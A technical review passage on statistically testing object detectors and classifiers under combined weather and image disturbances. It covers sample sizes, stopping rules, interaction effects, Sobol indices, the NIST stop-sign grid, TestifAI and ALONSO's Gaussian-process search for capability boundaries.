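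Random sampling found far fewer failures, though. In 200 images of handwritten digits, it found about 15 errors on average, while DeepEST, an adaptive method from *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021), found about 80. But DeepEST was one of the two methods with the least accurate estimates, so it is probably better to use separate test sets for estimating the score and for finding failures.

Latin hypercube and Sobol sampling spread the configurations more evenly than random sampling does. For 100 cases, a Latin hypercube divides each factor's range into 100 slices and places exactly one case in each slice. The amount of fog or darkness in the sample then depends little on chance, but the two may still occur together too rarely. A Sobol sequence is a fixed list of points that also fills combinations of factors evenly. For scores that change smoothly, its error can shrink almost in proportion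 to $1/N$, instead of the $1/\sqrt{N}$ of random sampling.

This gain applies only to the differences between configurations. In the running example, the total variance of one case is 0.09. Differences between the 27 configurations account for 0.0234 of this, and the other 0.0666 comes from some scenes being harder than others. Spreading the cases perfectly evenly over the configurations would therefore only reduce the number needed from 139 to 103. Latin hypercube and Sobol plans are more useful when each configuration gets so many scenes that its score is nearly exact, for example when the scores are used as data for a surrogate model.

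### How scores settle as cases are added

Measurements from recent studies mostly agree with the simple formulas. André and colleagues found that a classification score typically needs about 250 cases for an interval 0.1 wide (±0.05). The formula gives 246 at a score of 0.80. Segmentation needed only about 50, probably because each image provides thousands of pixels of evidence instead of one right or wrong answer. An interval half as wide typically needed about 250 images for segmentation and 1,000 for balanced accuracy. The segmentation tasks differed a lot, and a quarter of the models needed fewer than 50 images for the narrower interval.

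*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) measured how often giving a detector higher-resolution images harmed braking decisions in nuScenes. With 228 scenes, the result was 52.1%, with an interval from 47.9% to 56.5%. With 765 scenes, including the first 228, it was 47.7%, with an interval from 45.3% to 50.2%. The interval narrowed by a factor of 1.8, as expected if its width shrinks with the square root of the number of scenes. The later estimate fell slightly outside the earlier interval, so a result from a few hundred scenes can still change by several percentage points.

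Small test sets can also change which network comes first. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) drew 1,000 random test sets of 100 questions each from a larger collection of questions about images. Both the accuracy of the models and their ranking changed noticeably from one set to the next. Such changes are expected, because with 100 questions the standard error is 3 to 5 percentage points for any score between 0.5 and 0.9, so models a few points apart will often swap places.

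None of these studies measured how a detector's score stabilizes as more combinations of fog, rain and darkness are added. Based on the arithmetic, this seems to depend mainly on how much the score varies between combinations, which a tester can estimate from a small pilot test.

### When to stop

Checking the score during a test and stopping as soon as the answer looks clear raises the error rate, because each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real effect. If a tester checks ten times during a test with a nominal error probability of 5% and stops at the first significant result, the real error probability is about 19%.

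Sequential tests allow for checking the results repeatedly as cases come in. Wald's classic version compares two hypotheses, for example a true score of 0.95 against 0.90. Each correct case adds $\ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.054$ to a running total, and each failure subtracts $\ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693$. The detector passes when the total reaches 2.94 and fails when it reaches −2.94, which keeps both kinds of error at about 5%. A detector with a true score of 0.95 needs about 160 cases on average, while a test with a fixed number of cases needs about 290. Bad configurations fail much sooner, and the one that scores 0.12 in the running example would fail after about six cases. With thousands of configurations to judge, this greatly reduces the total number of cases needed.

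TestifAI, the tool by Arif and colleagues, uses a less formal rule. It processes the images in batches of 100 and stops when the score has changed by less than 0.005 over a window of three. In both the printed algorithm and the text, each score is for a single batch, not a running average. Scores for a batch of 100 move in steps of 0.01, so a change of less than 0.005 means no change. The algorithm checks three successive changes, so it stops only after four batches in a row have the same score.

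If the true score is 0.9, the probability that four given batches agree is about 1 in 850, so in a dataset of 10,000 images the rule would stop the test early only about 10% of the time. At 0.99 the probability is about 1 in 26, so the rule saves time mainly for scores close to 0 or 1. When the rule does stop a test, the agreement adds no precision. Four batches with 90 correct cases each give 360 correct cases out of 400, with a margin of ±0.03, so the 0.005 in the rule is not a bound on the error.

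A running average would behave very differently, because the average after batch $j$ moves by only $1/j$ of the gap between the new batch and the previous average. The changes therefore become small even if the score is still uncertain. At a true score of 0.9, the rule would typically stop testing after eight or nine batches, with a margin of about ±0.02. That is four times the 0.005 in the rule, but precise enough for many purposes.

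The published savings suggest that the software compares single batches rather than a running average. Running only the tests with up to two disturbances avoids 58% of all inferences. Early stopping raised this to between 61.6% and 83% for four of the five tasks and made no difference for the fifth. For the three tasks with at least 10,000 images, a running average would have avoided about 95% of the inferences. Arif and colleagues report that their settings gave good estimates in their experiments, which is plausible because testing often continues through most of the images under this rule.

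It would be simpler to stop when the interval is narrow enough. For a margin of ±0.02 at a score of 0.9, this takes about 865 independent cases. The tester should also set a minimum, such as the 81 cases that the normal approximation requires, so that a lucky streak at the start can't end the test.

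## Measuring interactions and predicting untested combinations

With enough scenes per configuration, a tester can trust the measured scores. Most configurations have never been run, so the tester has to predict their scores from the measured ones. This works if the effects of fog, rain and darkness combine in a regular way, but not if a detector works under any two of them and fails under all three.

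### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a vehicle detector gets these scores in dry weather:

| | Daylight | Low light |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Fog | 0.85 | 0.40 |

The main effect of a factor is the average change in the score when that factor changes. Fog lowers the score by 0.10 in daylight and by 0.40 in low light, so its main effect is −0.25. Low light lowers the score by 0.15 in clear weather and by 0.45 in fog, so its main effect is −0.30. If the daylight loss from fog and the clear-weather loss from low light added up, the detector would score 0.95 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.70 in fog and low light together. It scores 0.40, and the difference of 0.30 is the interaction.

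The combined effect can also be predicted by multiplying instead of adding. Fog alone leaves 89% of the clear-weather score and low light alone leaves 84%. Multiplying the clear-weather score by both percentages predicts 0.72 for the combination, compared with 0.70 from adding the two losses. The difference is small here, but the choice of rule can determine whether a small interaction is found at all.

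Interactions are also harder to measure than single scores, because the errors in all four scores contribute to the result. With 200 separate scenes per configuration, the interaction of 0.30 has a margin of error of about ±0.105. Narrowing that to ±0.05 takes about 880 scenes per configuration.

Two disturbances can also do less damage together than the sum of their separate effects. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) examines robot-control networks that act on camera images. For one of them, OpenVLA, correcting a lighting change cut the estimated risk of failure by 0.04, correcting a shifted camera view cut it by 0.19, and correcting both cut it by 0.86. Either disturbance alone was enough to make the robot fail, so an engineer who fixed only the lighting would see almost no benefit and might wrongly conclude that lighting didn't matter. A second network, π0.5, showed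 mostly additive effects under the same kinds of disturbance, so testers can't assume that interactions found in one network will occur in another.

Combinations of three disturbances show a similar mix. In a small pilot test of a model that reads text in images, *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) found that most of these combinations did about as much damage as the sum of the damage from each disturbance alone, or less. One explanation is that once one disturbance has made the text unreadable, the others can do little more damage.

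### One factor at a time or a full grid

The simplest test plan changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their normal values. For the detector above, it would give 0.95, 0.85 and 0.80 but miss the 0.40. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends such plans as a starting point when there are many factors and little time, but warns that they cannot detect interactions. Many driving datasets have the same limitation. *DRIVE-C* (2026), for example, applies exactly one disturbance to each video clip, although its scripts can combine several.

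A full grid runs every combination, and it uses the cases more efficiently than one might expect. Take three factors with two levels each and 800 cases. Changing one factor at a time gives four configurations of 200 cases, so the fog effect compares 200 cases with 200. The full grid has eight configurations of 100 cases, and half of all cases have fog, so the comparison is 400 against 400. Its margin is about 29% narrower, and the same cases also reveal the interactions. (The two fog effects aren't quite the same quantity. The first applies to dry daylight, and the second is an average over all combinations of rain and light.)

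Because the full grid is so large, a fractional design runs only a chosen part of it. With three two-level factors, a tester could run four of the eight configurations, switching low light on whenever exactly one of fog and rain is present. The tester then can't separate the effect of low light from the interaction of fog and rain. The nine-test covering array from the earlier section also mixes each main effect with interactions between the other factors.

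*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes fractional designs for finding the weaknesses of vision networks. Its example uses eight images to test five two-level factors, instead of the 32 needed to cover every combination. The paper describes the main effects in this design as unconfounded, which is only true if there are no interactions. A standard two-level design needs 16 configurations to separate five main effects from all pairwise interactions.

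The method found a fault that Sarkar planted by training a segmentation network on scenes with one fixed level of background complexity. Among six factors, background complexity had the highest F statistic, which compares the variation between a factor's levels with the variation within them. Its value was 89.8, and the next highest was 10.3. However, this test used 400 images with a balanced mix of factors, so it is not evidence that eight images are enough. Sarkar also analysed each factor separately and notes that networks with strong interactions may need larger designs.

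### Dividing up the variance

With many factors, a table of every effect becomes unreadable. Sobol indices summarise it by dividing the variance of the score among the factors and their interactions. For a score $Y$ and factors $X_1, \dots, X_k$, the two main indices are

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(E[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_{Ti} = \frac{E\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

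where $X_{\sim i}$ means all factors except $X_i$. The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the variance that factor $i$ explains alone. The total index $S_{Ti}$ also includes every interaction in which the factor takes part. With three factors, as *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) writes it out, $S_{T1} = S_1 + S_{12} + S_{13} + S_{123}$. A large gap between the two indices means strong interactions.

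If the four conditions in the table above are equally common, fog explains 36% of the variance, low light 51%, and their interaction only 13%. Yet the interaction lowers the detector's score from 0.70 to 0.40 when fog and low light occur together, so an interaction with a small index can still matter a lot for safety.

The indices are more informative for the detector that scores 0.93 in 26 configurations and 0.12 when fog, rain and low light are all at 1. Each factor has a first-order index of 0.08 but a total index of 0.69, so the factors clearly interact. The three-way interaction accounts for 31% of the variance. But this calculation needs a score for the bad configuration. If the tests missed it, the measured variance would be zero and the indices would be undefined.

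The usual way to estimate the indices without a full grid starts with two random sets of $N$ configurations, A and B. For each factor, the software makes a copy of A in which only that factor takes its values from B. For fog, comparing the results from A and the copy shows how much the output changes when only the fog values change, which gives the total index. Comparing the copy's results with those from B, which shares only the fog values, gives the first-order index. For $k$ factors, the procedure takes $N(k+2)$ evaluations.

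*Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026), a study of wireless links between vehicles and roadside equipment, uses $N = 8{,}192$. This takes almost no computation because each evaluation is just a formula. Testing a detector on three factors with the same $N$ would take 40,960 configurations, each with many scenes. If every factor has three levels, the full grid needs fewer configurations than this method for up to ten factors.

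A surrogate model, meaning a cheap statistical model fitted to measured results, can reduce the cost. Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, made 1,000 versions of one photograph of a weld by changing its brightness, rotation and tilt. They fitted polynomials to a classifier's output and calculated the indices from the coefficients:

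| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Tilt | 0.370 |
| Brightness | 0.171 |
| Rotation | 0.110 |
| Brightness and tilt | 0.162 |
| Rotation and tilt | 0.096 |
| Brightness and rotation | 0.030 |
| All three | 0.061 |

The single factors explain 65% of the variance and the interactions 35%. The total index for brightness is 0.42, about two and a half times its first-order index, so testing brightness alone would greatly understate its importance. (The paper's text gives brightness and rotation an influence of 0.03 each, but in its table this is the value for their interaction.)

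In a second experiment, on a classifier that checks emblems in BMW's factories, the interaction of brightness and rotation was the largest term, at 0.403. This is probably because the brightness went down to 0 lux, and in complete darkness an emblem's rotation makes no difference. The experiment used only 100 photographs, and the fitted polynomials had a relative error of 0.23, compared with 0.057 for the welds.

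Bahr and colleagues did not check whether the indices for one weld image hold for others. A driving test would need to average over many scenes, because too few would distort the result. With 200 scenes and a score of 0.93, chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of 0.018. If the true scores differ by only about 0.02 between configurations, nearly half of the measured variance is noise, and much of that noise will look like interactions.

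The standard indices also assume that the factors vary independently. *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2025) reports that laser signal scattering and rain intensity contributed most to the variation in lidar detection. But rain itself scatters laser signals, so these may not be separate causes.

When the data come from recordings, the tester can't choose the factor values. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, trained a model to predict pedestrian-detection errors from descriptions of the pedestrian and the surroundings. They then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the factors by averaging each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. In the table at the start of this section, the foggy night lowers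 performance by 0.55. Fog lowers it by 0.10 if added first and 0.40 if added second, so its share is 0.25, and low light gets the other 0.30. The shares add up to 0.55, but they split the interaction evenly between the two factors, so it is no longer visible.

### NIST's 972 approaches to a stop sign

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested every combination of settings for six factors at NIST. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph. Cloud, rain and fog are each set to 0, 33 or 67%. The sun has three compass directions and three heights: 57° above the horizon, 23° above it and 10° below it. The sign is fully visible, slightly hidden by a parked ambulance, moderately hidden by the ambulance, or hard to make out against a fire engine behind it. This gives 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second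 round added 1,056 harsher scenarios, which covered the simulator's full range of weather settings and included trees, bushes, graffiti and altered signs.

Five detectors processed the camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR. Each gives a confidence that a stop sign is present, and values below 0.20 count as zero. The test requires the mean of the five confidences to reach 0.75 before the car is 25.55 m from the sign, and to stay there. The distance comes from a formula for comfortable stopping:

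$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 f}$$

Here $s$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction of the road. At 48.3 km/h, with a reaction time of one second and a friction of 0.75 for dry asphalt, the formula gives about 25.8 m, close to the limit used in the study.

On wet asphalt with a friction of 0.25, the same formula gives 50.7 m. The study applies the dry limit to every simulated approach, including those in heavy rain, so a sign that the detectors first recognise at 30 m passes the test even though the car could not comfortably stop in time. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses this combination as an example of a dependency that testers must not ignore. Rain shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and lengthens the distance it needs to stop, so treating the two distances as independent underestimates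 the risk.

Fog and a low sun had the largest effects of the five weather variables. Denser fog lowered YOLOv8's confidence in all four occlusion conditions, and its confidence varied most when 67% fog coincided with a sun below the horizon. Vassilev and colleagues then describe eight difficult simulated cases in detail:

| Sign | Weather and sun | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it finally reaches 0.75 |
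|---|---|---|---|
| Behind ambulance | Clear, sun at 23° | 0 | 13.5 m |
| Behind ambulance | 67% rain, night | near 0 | 12.5 m |
| Behind ambulance | 67% rain, 33% cloud, day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Behind ambulance | 67% cloud, 33% rain, 33% fog, night | near 0 | 11–12 m |
| Behind tree | 100% cloud and rain, 57% fog, sun at 10° | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Altered | Clear, sun at 75° | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered | Clear, sun ahead at −10° | 0.40 | 8 m |
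| Altered | 71% fog, sun at 10° | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

Vassilev and colleagues conclude that the factors compound each other, but the four ambulance cases are weak evidence for this. The detectors already missed the sign in clear weather, and the worst weather delayed its detection by only about another 2 m. To measure the interaction, we would need the results for the same weather without the ambulance. The grid includes those runs, but the paper doesn't report them individually.

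The altered sign gives a better comparison. Mean confidence at the stopping distance was 0.40 with a high sun and no fog, and 0.02 with a low sun and dense fog. But fog and sun changed together, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed. The glare case is odd because the sun is 10° below the horizon, which counts as night elsewhere in the study.

A full grid would let researchers calculate every main effect and interaction exactly for this one stretch of road. The paper instead relies on heat maps and selected cases, and it doesn't state how many of the 972 scenarios passed. Each scenario is a single approach to a single sign, so the results may depend on that sign's position and background.

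The real-world check consisted of two drives with a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 10 mph, the mean confidence passed 0.75 at 28 m, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m, and recovered at 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. At 25 mph, it stayed near zero until the car was closer than its stopping distance of 19 m, and reached 0.75 at about 13 m. These drives confirm that hiding part of a sign can cause late or unstable detection outside a simulator. They don't test the findings on fog and low sun, and two drives are too few to tell whether speed caused the difference.

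Vassilev and colleagues call the full grid a fundamental limitation because its size kept them from testing more factors or finer levels. Adding one more weather variable with three levels would have raised the number of scenarios from 972 to 2,916, and using five levels for each of the existing five variables would have raised it to 12,500.

### What disagreement among detectors can show

The NIST study also uses the standard deviation of the five confidences as a warning. If three detectors give the stop sign a confidence of 0.90 and two give it 0, the standard deviation is 0.44, and at least two detectors are wrong. A high standard deviation is useful for unlabelled recordings because it shows which images a person should look at first. It is less necessary in a simulator, where the sign's position is already known.

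Agreement among the detectors is much weaker evidence. The standard deviation is zero both when all five detectors miss the sign and when all five are certain it is there. The first case occurred in the real drive at 25 mph, where the spread was very narrow and the mean was close to zero. Vassilev and colleagues treat a low mean with a narrow spread as a sign of systemic failure. All five detectors were trained on the same general photo collection, COCO, so they may well share blind spots.

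Confidences from different detectors aren't directly comparable. Mahin and colleagues found that DETR's confidence differed from its accuracy far more than the YOLO detectors' did, so some of the spread may reflect different confidence scales. Averaging the five detectors' confidences can also mislead, because a real vehicle is unlikely to combine detectors this way. If four detectors have a confidence of 0.9 and the fifth misses the sign, the mean is 0.72 and the test fails, even though a car using any one of the four would have detected the sign.

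### How TestifAI predicts triples

If a full grid is too expensive, a tester can run the simple combinations and predict the complicated ones. Arif and colleagues use TestifAI to do this for three or four disturbances. Take contrast, scale and blur, each with a level from 0 (absent) to 5, which gives 6³ = 216 configurations. One has no disturbance, 15 have one, 75 have two, and 125 have all three. TestifAI runs the first 91 and predicts the remaining 125. (If the order in which the software applies the disturbances matters, the total rises to 916.)

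The simplest prediction assumes that the disturbances act independently. If a network scores 0.9 under one disturbance, 0.8 under another and 0.7 under a third, it should score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under the first two and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under all three.

This multiplication only works if the network is nearly perfect on clean images. YOLOv11, one of the networks in the experiments, gets 82.2% of clean images right. Three disturbances with no effect would each give a score of 0.822, and the product, 0.555, would wrongly predict a large loss. Dividing each score by the clean score before multiplying them together, then multiplying the product by the clean score, would fix this.

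Independence is also unlikely because some scenes are harder than others. Suppose perception fails in 10% of scenes under one disturbance and in 20% under another. If the 10% are all among the 20%, the score under both disturbances can be as high as 0.80. If the two groups don't overlap, it is at most 0.70. A score below 0.70 therefore proves that in some scenes perception works under each disturbance alone but fails under both together, an interaction that safety engineers especially want to find.

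To check for independence, Arif and colleagues propose a chi-squared test. For every measured pair of disturbances, it compares the measured score $\hat r_\sigma$ with the product $r_\sigma$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{\sigma} \frac{(\hat r_\sigma - r_\sigma)^2}{r_\sigma(1-r_\sigma)/N}$$

If the prediction is 0.72 and the network scores 0.66 on 1,000 images, that pair adds 17.9 to the total. By chance alone, each pair should add about 1, so the total for all 75 pairs should be about 75. If it exceeds 96, the tester rejects independence at the usual 5% level. Otherwise, the tester can predict the triples by multiplication.

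The test's formula treats the product as exact, although both scores in it are measured with error. If each configuration used separate images, these errors would roughly double the chi-squared total, and the test would often reject independence when it holds. When all configurations use the same images, the errors are correlated and could raise or lower the total. With 10,000 images, even a difference of 0.01 is statistically significant, though it hardly matters in practice. Passing the test for every pair also doesn't prove that three disturbances are independent of each other, which Arif and colleagues describe only as likely under realistic conditions.

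They therefore use a random forest in their experiments. A decision tree splits the measured cases into small groups of similar configurations, using questions such as "is blur above 2?". Its prediction for a new configuration is the share of correct cases in that configuration's group. The forest averages the predictions of 100 such trees. They train it on the individual outcomes, right or wrong, of all cases with up to two disturbances, or on fewer cases when TestifAI's early stopping cuts a test short. Users can then ask for the average score of any region, such as "zoom above 2, or brightness 5 with blur 1".

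A forest can learn that blur and low contrast are especially bad together, but it cannot extrapolate. Every prediction is an average of measured scores, so it can't be lower than the worst of them. In the example with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, independence gives scores of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 for the pairs. A forest trained only on these configurations could not predict less than 0.56 for the triple, when the correct score is 0.504. Its predictions for the harshest triples will therefore tend to be too high. Arif and colleagues also let every tree use all the data and all the factors, so the 100 trees are probably almost identical.

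A simple formula avoids this limit. If pairs may interact but there is no additional three-way effect on the multiplicative scale, the score under disturbances $a$, $b$ and $c$ is

$$r_{abc} = \frac{r_{ab}\,r_{ac}\,r_{bc}\,r_0}{r_a\,r_b\,r_c}$$

where $r_0$ is the clean score. This gives 0.504 in the example, and 0.822 for the three harmless disturbances. It would have been a useful baseline for the forest, but the paper doesn't include one like it.

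### How accurate the predictions were

Arif and colleagues measured the full grids for five tasks, so they could compare every prediction with the true score. The tests with three disturbances used the first three in each row, and the tests with four used all of them:

| Task | Network and clean accuracy | Test inputs | Disturbances | Inferences saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5, 98.4% | 10,000 | brightness, zoom, motion blur, shear | 72.7% |
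| Small photographs | WideResNet, 94.7% | 10,000 | noise, brightness, JPEG compression, contrast | 61.6% |
| Driving images | YOLOv11, 82.2% | 1,000 | shift, scale, contrast, brightness | 73.2% |
| German traffic signs | CNN-SE, 97.6% | 12,630 | darkening, video coding errors, blur, exposure | 83% |
| Pairs of questions | RoBERTa, 91.2% | 1,000 | synonyms, typos, contractions, punctuation | 58% |

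Over 90% of the predictions were within 0.1 of the true score. This overstates how well the forest predicts untested combinations, because 91 of the 216 configurations were in the training data, and the forest largely reproduces those. If all the larger errors were among the 125 unseen triples, predictions for up to 21 of them (17%) could be off by more than 0.1. For the small photographs and the question pairs, however, every error was within 0.05, which is a good result.

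Arif and colleagues also compared averages over regions of the grid. The hardest region contains the 27 triples in which all three disturbances are at level 3 or above, and the forest was not trained on any of them. The largest error there across the five tasks was 0.109, more than the "less than 7%" aggregate error in the paper's abstract. The paper defines the error as the predicted score minus the true one, so a positive error is optimistic, but the paper describes positive errors as pessimistic. If the 0.109 is positive, the forest overestimated the network's robustness in the harshest conditions, as expected from a method that cannot extrapolate.

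They then tested whether starting with single and paired disturbances gives better predictions than running the same number of configurations chosen at random. They repeated the comparison ten times for each sample size, from 10% of the configurations upwards, and checked the predictions on the rest. Starting with single and paired disturbances gave consistently smaller errors, and for most tasks 20–30% of the configurations were enough. This also held for four disturbances, where only 171 of the 1,296 configurations have at most two disturbances.

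This result is surprisingly strong, since the forest has to predict all the hardest combinations from the simple ones. However, Arif and colleagues chose the forest's settings by their accuracy on measured triples, which could favour the method that has to predict triples. A tester who hasn't measured any triples could not tune the forest that way.

A full test of the question pairs took about 47 hours. Most of the savings in the table come from skipping the triples, and the rest come from early stopping.

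The two driving tasks don't include fog, rain or glare among their disturbances. Darkening is the only disturbance that resembles a condition in the running example, and shifting and scaling an image are quite unlike weather. The paper also doesn't define when YOLOv11 gets a whole driving image right, and this definition can greatly change a detector's score. The errors were small for the YOLOv11 task, but Arif and colleagues suggest that some combinations may have had little effect, which would make them easy to predict.

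### When three disturbances are worse than any two

No method based only on measurements of single and paired disturbances can detect a failure that occurs only when three combine. In the running example, the multiplication rule corrected for the clean score, the formula for triples and the random forest would all predict a score of 0.93 for the detector on a foggy, rainy night, but its actual score is 0.12.

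This error would be hard to see in an average, because one prediction that is wrong by 0.81 changes the mean by only 0.03 over a region of 27 triples and by less than 0.004 over all 216 configurations.

Arif and colleagues acknowledge that such failures can make the tool's results wrong, and they recommend running some triples when a tester suspects them. Choosing triples at random is not very effective, because if only one of 125 fails, a random 20 have a 16% chance of including it. Starting with the harshest makes more sense, because a failure that needs three strong disturbances will usually show up when all three are at level 5. This adds one configuration for each group of three factors.

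More factors make the prediction harder long before they make the tests unaffordable. With $k$ factors and $m$ levels besides zero, the number of configurations with at most two disturbances is

$$1 + km + \binom{k}{2}m^2$$

Suppose there are twelve factors, each with five disturbance levels and an undisturbed level. Testing the undisturbed baseline, every single disturbance and every pair takes 1,711 configurations, which is manageable. But the full grid has 2.2 billion configurations, with an average of ten disturbances present in each. Predicting those from pairs means extrapolating much further than the published experiments, which combine at most four disturbances. Weighting configurations by how often they occur reduces this problem, since most real drives have few disturbances at once.

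The choice of levels also limits the method. A forest's predictions change in steps, so it cannot interpolate between levels. Arif and colleagues argue that coarse levels are often enough to capture the trend. That is fair for an average, but setting the maximum fog density in which a car may drive requires finer levels. The method also needs a level at which each factor is absent. Fog has one, but the height and direction of the sun don't, so the tester has to choose a normal value for each.

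The NIST grid would be a good test of methods for predicting untested combinations. If the study's clear-weather baseline is level 0, only 84 of the 972 scenarios differ from it in at most two factors. Vassilev and colleagues have already run the other 888, so they could check how well results from the 84 predict the rest when fog, rain, low sun and a partly hidden sign really interact.

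## Mapping the boundary of acceptable conditions

A tester who only has to decide where a detector is good enough needs accurate predictions of its score near the pass threshold and hardly anywhere else. Tu, Suo and colleagues make this point about driving simulations in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. If the requirement is an F1 of at least 0.65, a prediction of 0.90 for a configuration whose true score is 0.80 is off by 0.10 but still leads to the right decision. If the prediction is 0.66 and the true score is 0.64, the error is only 0.02, but the tester approves a configuration in which the detector falls short.

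The capability boundary separates the configurations in which a detector meets its requirement from those in which it doesn't. With one factor, the boundary is usually a single point, such as a maximum fog density. With fog and darkness it is a line, and adding rain makes it a surface. Most tests should lie close to this boundary, but nobody knows where it is when testing starts.

### The first intensity at which detection fails

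The simplest approach is to increase one disturbance until the detector fails. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, did this with 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from the COCO photo collection. They added fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness or darkness in steps of 2.5%, from 0 to 100%. For each image $x$ they recorded the lowest intensity $i$ at which the detector's output no longer matched its output on the original image, and then averaged over the set of images $T$:

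$$\text{AFFC} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \min\{\,i : M(\phi(x,i)) \not\approx M(x)\,\}$$

Here $\phi(x,i)$ is the image after the disturbance, and two outputs match if they have the same class and their boxes overlap enough. Over the seven conditions, this first-failure intensity averaged 71.9% for Faster R-CNN, 43.5% for YOLO11s, 43.0% for YOLOv5s and 39.6% for Detectron2.

The measure takes little effort to apply and is easy to understand, but it tests whether the output stays the same, not whether it is correct. A detector that mistakes a van for a bus in clear weather and keeps doing so in thick fog gets a high score. The experiment also counted only the best-recognised object in each image, so a detector could stop detecting all the other cars without failing.

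Pettersen and Zhu treat 70% fog, the average level at which Faster R-CNN first failed, as a limit for safe operation. That is too generous, because the detector fails on many images at much lower levels. The fog level at which Detectron2 first failed had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Assuming a normal distribution, a detector with that spread around an average of 70% would already have failed on about a fifth of the images at 50% fog. The percentages also have no physical unit, as Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge.

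A sudden jump in the effect added by the editing software can also distort the result. In snow, the confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply between 0 and 2.5% intensity and then recovered, which suggests a fault in the artificial snow. The search stops at the first failure, so a failure caused by such a jump counts even if the detector recovers at the next step. Pettersen and Zhu tested the steps in order, which takes up to 40 tests per image. A binary search would take about six, but they didn't use one because it only works if a detector that fails at one intensity also fails at every higher one, and they don't know whether that is true.

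### Why separate limits do not settle mixtures

On average, YOLO11s first failed at 61% fog and at 40% rain. It could still fail at 30% fog and 20% rain together, because the two effects may interact.

Li and colleagues tested YOLO11s on a street scene with four vehicles. It meets the F1 requirement of 0.65 with either fog or low light alone at 0.25. With both at 0.25, it finds only one of the four vehicles, and F1 falls to 0.40.

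The full results cover three detectors and five factors: fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground. In 10 of the 15 tests with a single factor, the detector met the requirement at every level up to the maximum, so raising one factor at a time would have found no limit. With three factors at once, 19 of 21 tests had at least one failing configuration. Part of this increase is automatic, since any combination that includes a failing single factor also has failures.

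### How a Gaussian process fills the gaps

The method that Li and colleagues developed is called ALONSO, and its surrogate model is a Gaussian process. This model fits a smooth surface through the measured scores and gives an uncertainty for every point between them. It assumes that similar configurations have similar scores, and its kernel specifies how quickly that similarity fades with distance. In the usual form of the kernel that ALONSO uses, two configurations a distance $d$ apart have a correlation of

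$$\rho = e^{-d^2/(2\ell^2)}$$

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the length scale $\ell$ is 0.24. Neighbouring levels are 0.125 apart, which gives a correlation of 0.87. At a distance of 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.11.

Suppose the tester expects a score of 0.70 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and then measures 0.60 in one configuration. One level away, the prediction drops to 0.70 − 0.87 × 0.10 = 0.61, and its standard deviation shrinks to 0.05. Four levels away, the prediction is 0.69 and its standard deviation is almost 0.10. The chance of meeting a requirement of 0.65 is about 22% at the nearby configuration and 65% at the distant one. With more measurements, the model combines them in the same way, giving the most weight to the closest.

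Unlike the random forest in the previous section, the Gaussian process makes predictions that change smoothly, and its uncertainty shows where another test would be useful. However, its assumption of smoothness can be wrong.

### How ALONSO chooses the next test

ALONSO gives each factor nine levels, so three factors make a grid of 729 configurations. To measure one configuration, the software applies the same weather to all 7,481 labelled KITTI training images, runs the detector on them, and computes a single F1 from the pooled counts. Li and colleagues call this measurement a query.

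The requirement was set at 0.65 because that is the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three detectors reach in clear weather, where YOLO11s scores 0.782, Faster R-CNN 0.734 and RT-DETR-L 0.699. This value makes it possible to compare the detectors, but it isn't based on safety, and a manufacturer would need a much higher requirement.

The search for three factors starts with the eight corners of the grid, its centre and two random configurations. The Gaussian process then gives every unmeasured configuration a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, which the software rescales according to how large the model's errors have been so far. The probability that the configuration passes is

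$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - 0.65}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The product $p(1-p)$ measures how uncertain the verdict is. It is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and close to 0 when the verdict is nearly certain. Adding it up over all unmeasured configurations gives the total uncertainty $U$.

ALONSO shortlists up to 16 candidates: the eight whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 50% and the eight with the largest standard deviation. For each candidate, it calculates the expected drop in $U$ over the possible test scores. It then tests the candidate with the largest expected drop, refits the surface and repeats the process.

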